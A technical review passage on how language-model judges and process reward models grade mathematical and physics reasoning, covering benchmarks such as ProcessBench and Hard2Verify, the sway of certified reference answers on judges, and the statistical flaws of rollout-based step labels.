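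Two versions of the same model can also grade differently. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro graded proofs 0.34 points higher than Gemini 3.1 Pro with the same rubrics. The older version gave partial credit to work that the newer one scored at zero, but it was less likely to award a full 7. On 90 proofs with human grades, the newer version's grades were closer to the human grades on every measure. Researchers who change graders partway through a study can therefore mistake the effect of the new grader for a change in the quality of the proofs.

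Some leniency comes from giving partial credit to answers that contain no relevant proof. In *QEDBENCH*, a few solvers returned only the problem statement and an error message. The experts gave these 0, but GPT-5.2 Pro gave some 0.25 or 0.5, in one case with the explanation that the credit was for the problem context and formatting. It also gave 0.25 to a coherent proof of an unrelated theorem. These scores raise a judge's average but not its pass rate, because they are all far below the pass threshold of 0.9.

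GPT-5.2 Pro could also give a generous score to a solution in which it found a serious flaw. One problem asked for a function that belongs to one space of functions and to no other in the same family. GPT-5.2 Pro recognised that a solver's function also belonged to other spaces in the family, but gave the solution 0.5 for the part that worked. Judges in the main experiment had to give a score before justifying it, so a judge might notice a flaw too late to change the score. Gonzalez and colleagues report the same pattern in other runs that allowed a written analysis before or after the decision, but they don't say how often it occurred.

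They also suspect that dense mathematical notation raises the scores some judges give. Proofs with more notation got higher scores from Qwen 2.5 Max and Llama 4 Maverick, but the correlations were only 0.17 and 0.16, which would account for about 3% of the variation in scores. The correlations may also arise because better proofs contain more notation. The researchers found little sign that judges favoured proofs by models from their own family, with the largest effect being 0.03, for Gemini.

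There is less evidence about the newest judges. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) compares Claude Opus 5 with GPT-5.6 Terra, but on laboratory protocols instead of proofs. The two gave the same grade 81.2% of the time, and Claude Opus 5 gave slightly higher scores, averaging 0.471 against 0.414. The gap was widest, at 0.106, on answers that Claude Opus 5 had written. This could be favouritism, but the gap also tended to be wider for other high-scoring models, and without expert grades we can't tell which judge was more accurate.

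## Do models check the argument or the answer?

The better model judges can find wrong steps in proofs, which have no final answer to check. But when a judge is also given a reference answer, its verdict on the reasoning depends heavily on whether the solution matches that answer, even if the answer is wrong. The main evidence for this comes from experiments by Yeadon and colleagues, who gave model judges the same solutions with different information about the answer.

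### How well do models find the first wrong step?

In ProcessBench, a judge sees a problem and a solution but no reference answer, and must name the first wrong step or say that there is none. In one example, the task is to find a whole number n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°. The solution correctly reduces 568° to 208°, but its third step uses the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ), which is missing a minus sign. The solution therefore ends with 28 instead of 152, and a judge gets credit only for naming the third step.

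Zheng and colleagues measure accuracy separately on faulty and error-free solutions, then combine the two figures with a harmonic mean, which stays low if either figure is low:

F1 = 2 × faulty accuracy × error-free accuracy / (faulty accuracy + error-free accuracy)

On the competition problems, for example, Llama-3.3-70B located the error in 43.3% of faulty solutions and passed 94.6% of error-free ones. The arithmetic mean of these rates is about 69, but F1, their harmonic mean, is 59.4. A judge that passed every solution would have an F1 of 0.

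The table gives scores on ProcessBench and on *LSR-Ben*, which applies the same scoring to science and logic problems. GPRM-14B is a recent PRM from *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026).

| Judge | Kind of model | ProcessBench | *LSR-Ben* |
|---|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | General | 87.9 | Not tested |
| Gemini-3.8-flash | General | 84.4 | 64.4 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | General | 81.0 | 56.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | General | 80.1 | 58.9 |
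| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | PRM | 78.3 | 37.4 |
| GPRM-14B | PRM | 75.8 | Not tested |

Surprisingly, o1-mini, a small model from 2024, still has the highest ProcessBench score here. The scores come from different papers, so small gaps mean little. Newer judges may also be stricter than the annotators. GPT-5.5, with extended thinking turned off, flagged a step before the labelled error in 41.7% of the faulty solutions in *LSR-Ben*. Some of these flags must be false alarms, but others could mark flaws that the annotators missed or forgave, and the score counts both as mistakes.

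The PRMs in *LSR-Ben* had the opposite weakness. The four best PRMs passed the first error in 53% of faulty solutions on average, compared with 27% for the four best general models.

Checking the answer isn't enough to do well on ProcessBench, because a judge also has to name the faulty step, and 521 of the 2,221 faulty solutions have a right answer. Such solutions are much more common on hard problems. Among solutions with right answers, 3.5% had a faulty step on grade-school problems, compared with 51.8% on the olympiad problems in Omni-MATH. But the published scores combine faulty solutions that reach a right answer with those that reach a wrong one, so they don't show whether judges do worse when the answer is right.

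### Nine kinds of test in PRMBench

For PRMBench, Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, had GPT-4o plant errors in correct solutions from PRM800K. Their 6,216 test cases fall into three categories:

- Simplicity covers redundant steps and circular logic.
- Soundness covers false statements, contradictions between steps, rules borrowed from a field where they don't apply, and false statements made with great confidence.
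- Sensitivity covers missing conditions, subtly altered statements, and alternative solutions that are entirely correct.

A judge labels every step, and its score is the average of two F1 values, one for finding wrong steps and one for recognising right ones. This is the standard F1, which combines the share of flags that are correct with the share of errors found, so a judge loses points for false alarms. In *MedPRMBench* (2026), which uses the same formula for medical reasoning, one PRM caught 83.8% of wrong steps but scored only 56.1 because it also flagged many right ones. GPT-5.4 scored highest among the general models, at 75.4.

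In early 2025, people scored 83.8 on PRMBench and the best model scored 68.8. GPRM-14B has since reached 74.6. Much of the remaining gap is in simplicity, where people scored 81.0 and GPRM-14B scored 67.2. The gap is smaller in soundness, where people scored 84.3 and GPRM-14B scored 77.6.

The simplicity results are hard to interpret because a redundant step can be true, and would pass under the rules that Pandit and colleagues or Yeadon and colleagues use. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B scored 73.9 on soundness but only 54.6 on simplicity, which may be because it was trained on a different definition of a bad step. The planted errors are also imperfect, since volunteers who checked a tenth of the test cases accepted the changes as correct and reasonable in just over 92% of them.

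### Proofs leave no answer to compare

*Hard2Verify* is better evidence that models can check an argument, because 78.5% of its solutions are to open-ended problems, such as proofs. Pandit and colleagues tested 29 judges on three tasks and scored them with the same harmonic mean as ProcessBench. GPT-5, the best judge, scored 85.8 at labelling individual steps, 89.5 at deciding whether a whole solution was correct and 69.7 at naming the first error. Its first-error score rose to 75.7 when the researchers took the first error from GPT-5's step-by-step labels instead of asking for it directly.

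Weaker judges scored far lower on the first-error task than on ProcessBench. Llama-3.3-70B fell from 58.0 on ProcessBench to 2.5 on the first-error task, and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B fell from 78.3 to 37.3. These judges accepted nearly every step. Seed-OSS-36B, an open model, accepted the step where Gemini 2.5 Pro had generalised from a single point.

When a judge fails, its explanations can show what it did instead of checking. *C2-Faith* (2026) reports that when o4-mini caught a step that researchers had altered, it tended to write that the step did not follow or contradicted something earlier, whereas it tended to write that the step "directly follows" when it missed the change. Missed steps more often contained procedural words such as "let" and "substitute", while steps with concrete formulas were easier to catch.

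Pandit and colleagues also found that judges that were better at solving hard problems tended to be better at finding errors. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) raises the related worry that a model that can't tell whether an answer is right may lack the knowledge to judge the reasoning. This is plausible, but checking can be easier than solving. When the three models that wrote the *Hard2Verify* solutions judged their own work, they labelled a larger share of steps correctly than they had got right when solving the problems.

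Newer methods separate finding errors from checking them. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026), one model call proposes possible errors and another checks each proposal. On research-level proofs, gpt-oss-120b separated good solutions from bad ones with an AUROC of 0.68. (AUROC is the chance that a judge ranks a random bad item as more suspect than a random good one, so guessing gives 0.5.) When the same model only had to judge whether a proposed error was real and serious, its AUROC was 0.90. On *Hard2Verify*, with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, the method rejected 84.7% of invalid ones, compared with 69.2% for repeated voting. It also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that the researchers gave it.

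In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-5.4 mini eight times on each *Hard2Verify* solution and counted a step as wrong if any run flagged it. This caught around 90% of the wrong steps, though each extra run can add false alarms. Rewriting the proof as self-contained claims before checking it caught about as many errors with fewer false alarms.

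None of these judges had a reference solution, so their successes must come largely from checking the argument.

### Eight judges, with and without the answer

Yeadon and colleagues used the 237 physics solutions that physicists and language models had labelled. Of these, 130 had a right answer and no error, 83 had a wrong answer, and 24 had a right answer but a faulty step. The eight judges ranged from Qwen3-32B, a fairly weak model, to Anthropic's Fable 5. They saw each solution under several conditions:

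- **Blind:** the problem and the solution only.
- **Hint:** the reference answer as well, described as unverified and possibly wrong.
- **Certified:** the reference answer, described as known to be correct.
- **Revise:** the judge's own blind verdict, followed by the certified answer and a chance to change its mind.

The certified prompt also warned that a solution can reach the right answer and still contain a false step.

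Without the answer, the judges varied enormously:

| Judge | Faulty solutions flagged | Clean solutions flagged | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 97.2% | 92.2% | 0.525 |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.6% | 62.0% | 0.528 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76.9% | 17.8% | 0.795 |
| Fable 5 | 72.6% | 3.9% | 0.844 |

DeepSeek-V4-Flash would come first if the researchers had counted only the errors caught, but it flagged nearly everything.

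Average balanced accuracy rose from 0.637 in the blind condition to 0.712 with the hint and 0.796 with the certified answer. This increase may not reflect better checking of the reasoning, because a program that only compared each solution's final answer with the reference would have scored 0.888. It would catch all 83 faulty solutions with wrong answers (78% of the faulty solutions), miss the 24 with correct answers, and never flag a clean solution.

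Splitting the solutions by type shows where the improvement came from. The percentages below follow from the published averages and are approximate:

| Type of solution | Flagged blind | Flagged with certified answer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer (83) | 65% | 95% |
| Right answer, faulty step (24) | 52% | 44% |
| Right answer, no error (130) | 35% | 24% |

When given the certified answer, the judges flagged solutions with wrong answers much more often, with the rate rising by 0.299. On the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty steps, the rate fell by 0.083 (95% interval −0.196 to +0.030). This is no evidence of improvement and no firm evidence of a decline. The rates in the last two rows of the table fell by similar amounts. The certified answer mostly made the judges more willing to pass any solution that agreed with it, whether or not the reasoning was sound.

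Giving judges the certified answer also nearly eliminated the difference between strong and weak judges on solutions with wrong answers. Qwen3-32B, which had been close to guessing in the blind condition, flagged 96.2% of these solutions, and Fable 5 flagged 98.8%.

Localisation improved less. The share of faulty solutions where the judge named the exact step rose from 26.1% to 37.9%, and much of this gain came from judges flagging more of the faulty solutions. When they named a step in one, it was the right step about 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it. The extra solutions they flagged were probably harder, so the answer may have improved localisation by more than this difference. The share of faulty solutions where judges flagged a step after the true first error also rose, from 21% to 35%. This would happen if judges worked backwards from a wrong conclusion, though the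 experiment can't confirm that they did.

Localisation was best in the revise condition, at 0.418. After seeing the certified answer, judges flagged 93.8% of the wrong-answer solutions they had previously passed, but only 18.0% of the right-answer solutions whose faulty step they had missed.

Even a blind judge may be checking the answer in part, because it can solve the problem itself and compare. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) describes a method that encourages this, which made judges better at rejecting wrong answers when their own answer was right, but worse overall when their own answer was wrong. Yeadon and colleagues also showed judges one step at a time, hiding everything after it, because a judge that monitors a model at work may have to act before the model reaches a conclusion. Exact localisation fell to 0.196. This fits the idea that judges use the conclusion as a clue, but judging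 each step separately also gave them more chances to raise a false alarm.

### Swapping the certified answer

These comparisons involve different solutions, and the wrong-answer solutions might have contained more obvious errors. Yeadon and colleagues therefore ran a second experiment, keeping each solution fixed and changing only the answer the prompt gave as correct. They used seven of the judges, leaving out Kimi K3 because they couldn't reduce the randomness in its output.

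The first test used 82 solutions with wrong answers and gave the judge each solution's wrong answer as the correct one. For example, a solution might make a mistake at step 4 and end with 12 when the true answer is 9. The original condition gave the judge 9 as the correct answer, while this test gave it 12.

The share of solutions flagged fell by 65.9 percentage points, from roughly 95% to 29%. It was also 38.9 points lower than in the blind condition, so a false certificate that matched the conclusion was much worse than no certificate.

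The judges also passed solutions in which they had already found an error. In 177 cases, a judge working blind had identified the exact first error. Judges passed 98 of these solutions (55%) when the false answer was certified as correct, but only 2 when the true answer was.

Stronger judges also missed more errors with the false certificate. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 84.1% of the solutions blind and 26.8% with the certificate, while Fable 5 fell from 83.3% to 19.2%. With the certificate, both caught fewer errors than any of the other five judges had caught blind.

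In the reverse test, the researchers took 50 clean solutions and certified a wrong answer another model had given to the same question. The flagging rate rose by 0.580. Counting each judge's verdict separately, the judges flagged 199 solutions they had passed when the true answer was certified. In 165 of these cases (82.9%), they blamed a step inside the argument instead of the conclusion.

That last figure is less damning than it seems, because the prompt asked for the first false step and a judge that believed the certificate had to name one. A judge picking at random from a ten-step solution would name one of the first nine steps 90% of the time. But anyone who used these verdicts as labels would still mark sound steps as wrong, and the labels would not show that the supposed errors came from the certificate.

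### An answer label in disguise

If a judge can see the reference answer, its step labels may therefore record little more than whether the solution agrees with that answer. For example, the algebra solution reaches the correct answer, 14, after a sign error at step 3. If the judge sees that 14 is the certified answer and passes the solution, all five steps enter the training data as examples of correct reasoning, including the wrong one. If the answer key wrongly said 12, the judge might mark a good step in a correct solution as the first error, and that label would enter the training data too.

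Judges that see the same answer can agree because of that answer, so high agreement between them wouldn't reveal the problem. In the swapping experiment, all seven judges' assessments shifted in the same direction.

This matters most when reference answers are wrong, which isn't rare in hard benchmarks. Yeadon and colleagues rejected the reference answer to 16 of the 99 physics questions they reviewed closely, and gave their judges corrected answers where they kept the question. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026), experts reviewed 56 challenges from the physics benchmark CritPt and found errors in 21, though these included poorly specified questions. If a model reproduces a mistaken reference answer, a judge that sees the reference may pass the faulty argument because the answers match.

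Similar problems occur when models mark whole answers. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), models sometimes gave correct physics answers almost no marks because the answers disagreed with a deliberately false reference solution. The models still ranked answers fairly well. Gemini 3 Pro's rank correlation with human marks was 0.845 without a reference solution and 0.744 with the false one.

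Models don't always follow the reference, however. *Judging Against the Reference* (2026) reports that in factual question answering, judges often ignored a supplied reference that conflicted with their own answer. The problem almost disappeared when the researchers replaced the reference with one that matched the judge's answer. Judges may rely on their own answer for a familiar fact but follow the reference on a very hard physics question because they have no firm answer to it. This can't fully explain the difference, because judges in the physics experiment also dropped errors they had correctly located.

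Human labels could have the same weakness. OpenAI's labellers saw the final answer, and the ProcessBench experts saw a reference solution. Yeadon and colleagues also had the reference answers when labelling, and acknowledge that this could have made subtle errors easier to miss in solutions with correct answers. None of these projects gave people false answers to see how their labels changed, so the size of the effect on people is unknown.

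### Is it rational to trust the answer?

Yeadon and colleagues accept that relying on a certified answer is not necessarily irrational. In their data, 107 of the 237 solutions (45%) contained an error, including every solution with a wrong answer but only 24 of the 154 with a right answer (16%). A judge who knows that the answer is right should therefore be less suspicious of the reasoning. The judges were told in the prompt that the answer was correct, and they had no particular reason to doubt it.

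This is a good defence of the judges if their job is to predict whether a solution contains an error, but a weaker one if their job is to produce step labels. A developer who has a trusted answer can easily compare it with a solution's conclusion, so step labels are meant to add what that comparison can't provide. The certified answer did not measurably help the judges find errors in solutions that had reached the right result, where comparing answers can't reveal them.

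It also doesn't fully justify dropping errors that the judges had already located. A right answer makes an error less likely, but it doesn't make a false equation true, and the prompt included a warning about this. Some of the blind findings may have been tentative enough for a trusted answer to outweigh them, but 55% is a large share to drop.

### Only two of the hidden errors were essential

The most important limitation concerns the 24 solutions with right answers and faulty steps. Yeadon and colleagues sorted their errors by how much the conclusion depended on them:

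| Role of the error | Solutions |
|---|---|
| Repaired later, or made while exploring an approach | 8 |
| Claim not needed for the answer | 7 |
| Calculation error that didn't change the result | 7 |
| Essential to the argument | 2 |

In one of the two essential cases, the question asked how a mute changes certain properties of a violin, including whether a resonance frequency goes up or down. The model correctly answered "down", but its reason was that the amplitude decreases. The frequency goes down because the mute adds mass. In the other case, a model had to count how many values in a physical system lie below 14. It wrongly argued that two of them were identical, but its count was right because the two values, about 11.79 and 11.85, are both below 14.

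The remaining 22 errors were real under the labelling rule, but many readers would forgive them. One model, for example, used a wrong factor in two parts of a calculation, and the two factors cancelled. A judge that passed this solution would get the first-error label wrong without endorsing a wrong result. The 24 solutions therefore provide little evidence about whether judges miss an argument that fails even though its answer is right. Across the judges, the flagging rate fell from 88% to 56% on the two essential cases, but two solutions are far too few to support a conclusion.

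The swapping experiment provides stronger evidence because it used more solutions and depended mainly on whether the final answers were right, which the physicists and the labelling models had almost always agreed on. Its false certificates were deliberate, though, so the falls in accuracy show how strongly judges respond to agreement with an answer, not how often they would fail with a good answer key. The 50 clean solutions were also a selected group, since each was for a question that another model had answered wrongly. All the errors were ordinary physics mistakes, and the experiments didn't test how judges would handle solutions written to fool them.

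## What do automatically made step labels measure?

Having experts read every step is slow and expensive, so developers often use a program to make the labels. The most common method needs only an answer key. It measures how often a particular model gets the right answer when it continues from a step, and nobody reads the step itself.

### How rollout labels work

The method goes back to *Math-Shepherd* (2023), which used it to train a PRM without any human labels. A program labels a step as follows:

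1. It gives a model the problem and the solution up to and including that step.
2. It has the model finish the solution N times, with enough randomness for the continuations to differ. N is often 8.
3. It compares each final answer with the answer key and counts the matches, c.
4. It turns the count into a soft label or a hard label.

soft label = c / N

hard label = 1 (right) if c is at least 1, otherwise 0 (wrong)

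In the earlier algebra example, 2 of 8 rollouts from the faulty step 3 succeed, so the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

The soft label estimates p, the chance of reaching the right answer from this step, which depends on the model as well as the step. Zhang and colleagues therefore distinguish a reward model, which should judge whether the current step is correct, from a value model, which predicts whether the solution will succeed. A PRM trained on rollout labels is closer to a value model. At the last step, the answer is already written, so every rollout ends the same way and the label shows only whether that answer matches the answer key, regardless of the reasoning.

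The difference also affects how to combine step scores. Suppose a model has a 0.5 chance of success after each of four steps. Multiplying the four estimates gives 0.06, but the chance that the solution succeeds is still 0.5, because each estimate already allows for everything that could go wrong later. Zhang and colleagues found that, in best-of-N selection, PRMs trained on rollout labels did better when they used only the last step's score. For PRMs trained on labels from people or a model judge, the product of the step scores or the lowest score worked better.

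### Rejecting sound steps and accepting false ones

If each rollout succeeds with probability p, all N fail with probability (1 − p)^N, and the hard label is then "wrong".

Suppose a step is sound, but the problem is so hard that the model finishes it correctly only 10% of the time. With N = 8:

chance that the sound step gets the label "wrong" = 0.9^8 ≈ 0.43

Now suppose a step is false, but the model recovers from it 20% of the time, by noticing the mistake or by making another that cancels it:

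chance that the false step gets the label "right" = 1 − 0.8^8 ≈ 0.83

The label for the sound step is close to a coin toss. Two separate runs of the same program would give it the same label only 51% of the time. More rollouts make the labels repeatable, but they don't make both of them correct:

| Rollouts | Sound step labelled wrong | False step labelled right |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 66% | 59% |
| 8 | 43% | 83% |
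| 32 | 3% | 99.9% |

With 32 rollouts, both labels are highly reliable, and the one on the false step is almost always incorrect.

A stricter rule doesn't help either. If the program required two successes out of eight, it would accept the false step only 50% of the time but reject the sound one 81% of the time. No threshold can sort these two steps correctly, because the false step has the higher success rate. Zhang and colleagues tried thresholds from one success in eight to seven in eight, and their PRMs got worse at both finding errors and selecting answers as the threshold rose. They recommend accepting a step after a single success.

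The chance of a false alarm also grows with the number of steps. If a model's success rate stays at 30% through ten sound steps, each step has a 6% chance of being labeled "wrong", but the chance that at least one of them is labeled "wrong" is 45%. The program would then mark a first error in a solution that has none.

### How often are the labels wrong?

*Math-Shepherd* compares hard labels with hand labels on 160 steps. With four rollouts, 86% of the hard labels were correct, and accuracy fell as the number of rollouts increased. This may be because extra rollouts mostly give the model more chances to recover from false steps. The drop would be hard to explain if too little sampling were the only problem.

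*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* reports much lower accuracy. Hard labels matched the human labels in PRM800K's test data only 61% to 67% of the time, depending on which of seven models produced the rollouts. Bigger models didn't reliably produce more accurate labels. A mathematics model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 65.5%, while a general one with 32 billion reached 63.1%. Some of the disagreement comes from the rules for human labelling, since OpenAI told its labellers to reject true steps that were too hard to check.

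One of the paper's examples asks for the sum of the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly reaches 10101 = 3 × 7 × 481, then treats 481 as prime and answers 484. But 481 is 13 × 37, so the answer should be 40. A PRM trained on rollout labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100. Such a step could earn a "right" label because a model can recover from it by trying to divide 481 by 13. In another example, the same PRM scored a correct conversion of 212 in base 3 to 23 at only 40.3.

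In *SCAN*, Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025) used four models to label the 3,400 solutions in ProcessBench, with eight rollouts per step, and compared the first step labelled wrong with the first error that experts had marked. They also measured how often each model solved each problem in 16 attempts from the beginning. Labels that placed the error too early were concentrated on problems the model rarely solved. For the stronger of the two models they discuss in detail, labels that placed the error too late were concentrated on problems it usually solved. The weaker model's late labels were spread more evenly.

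A stronger sampling model is less likely to fail after a correct step but more likely to recover from an incorrect one, so replacing a weak model with a strong one can exchange one labeling error for the other.

### Rollouts, a model judge and people

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of PRMs trained on human and rollout labels also included a PRM trained on labels from a model judge, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct. The judge labelled the steps of the same 860,000 solutions that they had labelled with rollouts. The human labels came from PRM800K. The table gives each PRM's F1 on the easiest and hardest ProcessBench problems, followed by the two accuracies used to calculate F1 for the hardest problems.

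| Source of labels | F1, grade school | F1, Omni-MATH | Errors located, Omni-MATH | Error-free solutions passed, Omni-MATH | Average F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollouts | 74.0 | 19.8 | 12.1% | 54.4% | 40.1 |
| Model judge | 60.9 | 36.1 | 22.3% | 95.4% | 46.5 |
| People | 68.2 | 44.3 | 29.8% | 86.3% | 56.5 |

Only the first two rows compare labels on the same solutions, but the rollout PRM's results still fit the calculations above well. It did best on grade-school problems, where a capable model nearly always finishes correctly from a sound step. On olympiad problems it rejected almost half of the error-free solutions, as one would expect if it had learned to treat a step as wrong when the problem was hard to finish from there.

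Other rollout labels can produce a lenient PRM instead, so you can't tell whether a dataset's labels are too strict or too lenient just from knowing they came from rollouts. When Zhang and colleagues trained the same base model on the public dataset from *Math-Shepherd*, the PRM passed 95.0% of the error-free Omni-MATH solutions but located only 4.0% of the errors.

Automatically made labels are particularly unreliable for wrong steps in solutions that reach the right answer. Such a solution is itself a successful continuation from each of its steps, including the wrong one, and other rollouts from that step may also succeed. Going by the published rates, the PRM trained on the *Math-Shepherd* data located the error in about 4% of the 521 such solutions in ProcessBench, compared with about 33% for the PRM trained on human labels.

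### Keeping the labels that agree

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic methods by keeping a solution only if the rollouts and the model judge agreed on where its first error was. This left about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. A PRM trained on this smaller set found errors about as well as one trained on all the judge's labels, and much better than one trained on all the rollout labels.

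Hard and soft labels gave similar results before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards. The researchers attribute this to sound steps on difficult problems getting soft labels well below 1, which blurs the line between right and wrong steps. Eight rollouts also give only a rough estimate of a step's success rate. If the true rate is 0.5, the soft label will be 0.25 or less, or 0.75 or more, about 29% of the time.

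Their final PRMs were trained on a larger filtered set. The smaller PRM, with 7 billion parameters, scored 73.5 on ProcessBench, while the much larger model used as the judge scored 61.2 when asked to find errors directly. The smaller PRM therefore learned more from the filtered labels than it could have by imitating the judge. It also located the error in about 56% of the 521 solutions with right answers and faulty steps.

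Keeping only the steps where the rollout label and the judge's label agree can make the remaining labels more accurate. Suppose rollout labels are correct 65% of the time, the judge's labels are correct 80% of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. Both will be correct on 52% of steps and both wrong on 7%. The filter therefore keeps 59% of the steps, and 88% of the labels on those steps are correct.

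That gain depends on the two methods making unrelated mistakes, which is doubtful for some kinds of error. A small slip that a model easily repairs may also be easy for a judge to overlook. Both methods would then accept the faulty step, and the filter would count their agreement as evidence that the step is correct.

A shared source of information can have the same effect. *DC-W2S* (Chan, Hajiramezanali and colleagues, 2026) uses agreement to rank labels for reasoning about biology, such as whether switching off one gene affects another. The labels come from rollouts and from a language model given three different prompts. The paper chooses which labels the PRM learns from based on whether the labellers agree on a step and whether they tend to agree on the 20 most similar steps in the data. This is sensible, since few biologists can label hundreds of thousands of solutions. But all three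 prompts include the correct final answer, and the rollout labels depend on it too. The experiments with certified answers showed that judges that see the same answer can agree because of it.

### Correcting for the model's ability

Other methods try to repair the rollout labels themselves. One approach is to compare a step's success rate with the model's success rate from the start of the problem. Sun, Du and colleagues (2025), in *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model*, call this ratio the step's contribution:

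contribution = success rate after the step / success rate from the start

They label a step as right if the ratio is above 0.5. (They weight rollouts by how probable the model finds the text instead of counting them equally, and average over two models.) Suppose the sound step with a 10% success rate belongs to a problem the model solves 10% of the time, and the false step with a 20% rate belongs to one it solves 80% of the time. The ratios are 1 and 0.25, so the rule now labels both steps correctly.

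The ratio rule doesn't always work. If a false step lowers the success rate only from 60% to 55%, the ratio of the two rates is 0.92 and the step passes. A true statement that leads the model into a difficult method could lower the rate from 60% to 20%, and the rule would reject it. Sun and colleagues examined 1,000 steps from PRM800K and found that some steps that people had marked wrong still had successful rollouts. Steps with higher ratios were more often right, but the ratios of right and wrong steps overlapped.

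Their PRM, trained on only 50,000 labelled steps, selected correct answers slightly more often than one trained on PRM800K for two of the three models they tested. With 128 solutions per problem from the small model Phi-3-mini, for example, the selected answer was correct 57.2% of the time, compared with 56.2%. But these tests, like OpenAI's, check only final answers.

*StepWiser* describes rules that compare the success rate after a step with the rate before it. In the paper's example, one step raises the rate from 10% to 50% and another lowers it from 60% to 55%. The one-success rule, which requires only one successful completion, is likely to label both steps correct, while a rule based on change can distinguish them. Labels based on change measure progress, which Setlur and colleagues want to reward, but a false step that barely lowers the success rate will still look nearly harmless.

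Small changes also take many rollouts to measure. With eight rollouts before the step and eight after it, the standard error of the difference is about 25 percentage points, five times the drop from 60% to 55%. Reducing it to 2.5 points would take nearly 800 rollouts on each side.

**Self-denoising.** Ding and colleagues also divide each step's success rate by the success rate from the start, capping the result at 1. They use these soft labels only for steps near the first one with no successful rollouts, where the error's location is most uncertain, and use hard labels for earlier steps. To save compute, they run rollouts only on solutions with wrong answers. When a model usually solves a problem, they accept its right-answer solutions as error-free without checking the steps.

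A PRM trained on 197,000 samples labelled in this way scored 59.1 on ProcessBench, compared with 56.5 for one trained on PRM800K. This is impressive for labels made by three small models. (The paper also highlights a rise from 19.9 to 59.1, but 19.9 is the score of the untrained base model acting as a judge, so that rise doesn't measure the effect of removing noise.) The higher average comes from the easier problems, though. On OlympiadBench, the new PRM passed only 47.8% of error-free solutions, compared with 87.3% for the PRM trained on human labels, so adjusting the labels hasn't removed the tendency to reject sound steps on hard problems.

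**Noise-aware training.** *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* describes a two-stage repair for noisy labels. First, the filter mentioned earlier, which discounts rollouts that explicitly correct the step, raises the labels' agreement with people to between 67% and 71%. The researchers then train a PRM on these labels and use it to score the training steps. They replace a label with the PRM's score wherever the two differ by more than a threshold, then train again. They repeat this process, lowering the threshold from 0.3 to 0.2 to 0.1.

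| Training labels | ProcessBench F1 | Best-of-8 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rollout labels | 30.4 | 71.5% |
| After discounting self-corrections | 44.3 | 74.7% |
| After replacing doubtful labels | 57.4 | 75.9% |

The improvement is large for finding errors but smaller for selecting answers, since a majority vote among the eight answers already gets 75.8%.

The researchers justify replacing labels by arguing that little noise remains after the filter, so a strong disagreement between the PRM and a label probably means the label is wrong. Their figures don't support this very well, because about three labels in ten still differ from human judgments. The replacement works anyway, probably because a PRM learns patterns that hold across many solutions and so doesn't reproduce every isolated mistake. Replacement can't correct consistent labeling mistakes, because the PRM will learn them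 and its predictions will match the wrong labels.

### Adding noise to human labels

Researchers can also study label errors by adding them deliberately. In *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025) randomly flipped some of the human labels in PRM800K, varying both the share of solutions affected and the chance of flipping each step's label within those solutions. They then trained PRMs with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters and tested how well these distinguished right answers from wrong ones on grade-school problems.

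Discriminative PRMs, which read a step and output a score, were highly sensitive to the noise. Generative PRMs, which write out a check of each step before giving a verdict, held up better. The main text shows the drops in F1 only in a plot, without figures for their size, so the direction of this result is clearer than its magnitude.

Randomly flipped labels can do more damage than their rate suggests. If each label has a 10% chance of being flipped, 65% of error-free ten-step solutions would get at least one false "wrong" label, and training on a solution normally stops at the first "wrong" label.

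Lee and colleagues suggest that random noise can keep a generative model from memorising its training data too closely. The way they made the data may also matter. They have a language model write checks of each solution, and keep a check only if its verdicts match the labels. If they flipped labels before this comparison, it would remove many of the added errors, because a competent check would often disagree with a flipped label.

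Randomly flipping labels imitates rollout errors poorly, because rollout errors are concentrated on particular kinds of step and a PRM can learn them as a pattern. A model that tolerates random noise might still learn to reject sound steps on hard problems.

Lee and colleagues recommend outcome reward models when step labels are noisy or solutions are long. They prove that, under certain assumptions, the expected squared error in the logarithm of a PRM's score grows at least in proportion to the number of steps, while an outcome model's error stays below a bound that doesn't depend on length. The result for PRMs makes intuitive sense because multiplying many uncertain scores compounds their errors. But Lee and colleagues assume that the variation in an outcome model's error stays bounded as solutions get longer, so their proof can't show that outcome models have this advantage.

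Their experiments give more direct support. On questions from 14 fields, including law and health, discriminative outcome models did about as well as discriminative PRMs, and generative outcome models did best. The step labels came from a language model that was shown the correct answer and told that contradicting it was one reason to call a step bad. In mathematics, with PRM800K's human labels, discriminative PRMs mostly beat discriminative outcome models. Generative outcome models were still slightly better than either kind of PRM at selecting answers. Worse labels may explain why discriminative PRMs lost their advantage across the 14 fields, but the subjects and solution lengths also differed.

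### Filtering can remove long solutions

Generative PRMs did worst on the 14 fields, although they had resisted random noise in mathematics. Lee and colleagues attribute this to the filter, which keeps a solution only if the written check matches the labels on every step. Long solutions are therefore more likely to be removed. If the check and the labels match on each step 95% of the time, a five-step solution has a 77% chance of passing the filter, and a 30-step solution has only a 21% chance. The PRM then learns mostly from short solutions but has to judge long ones.

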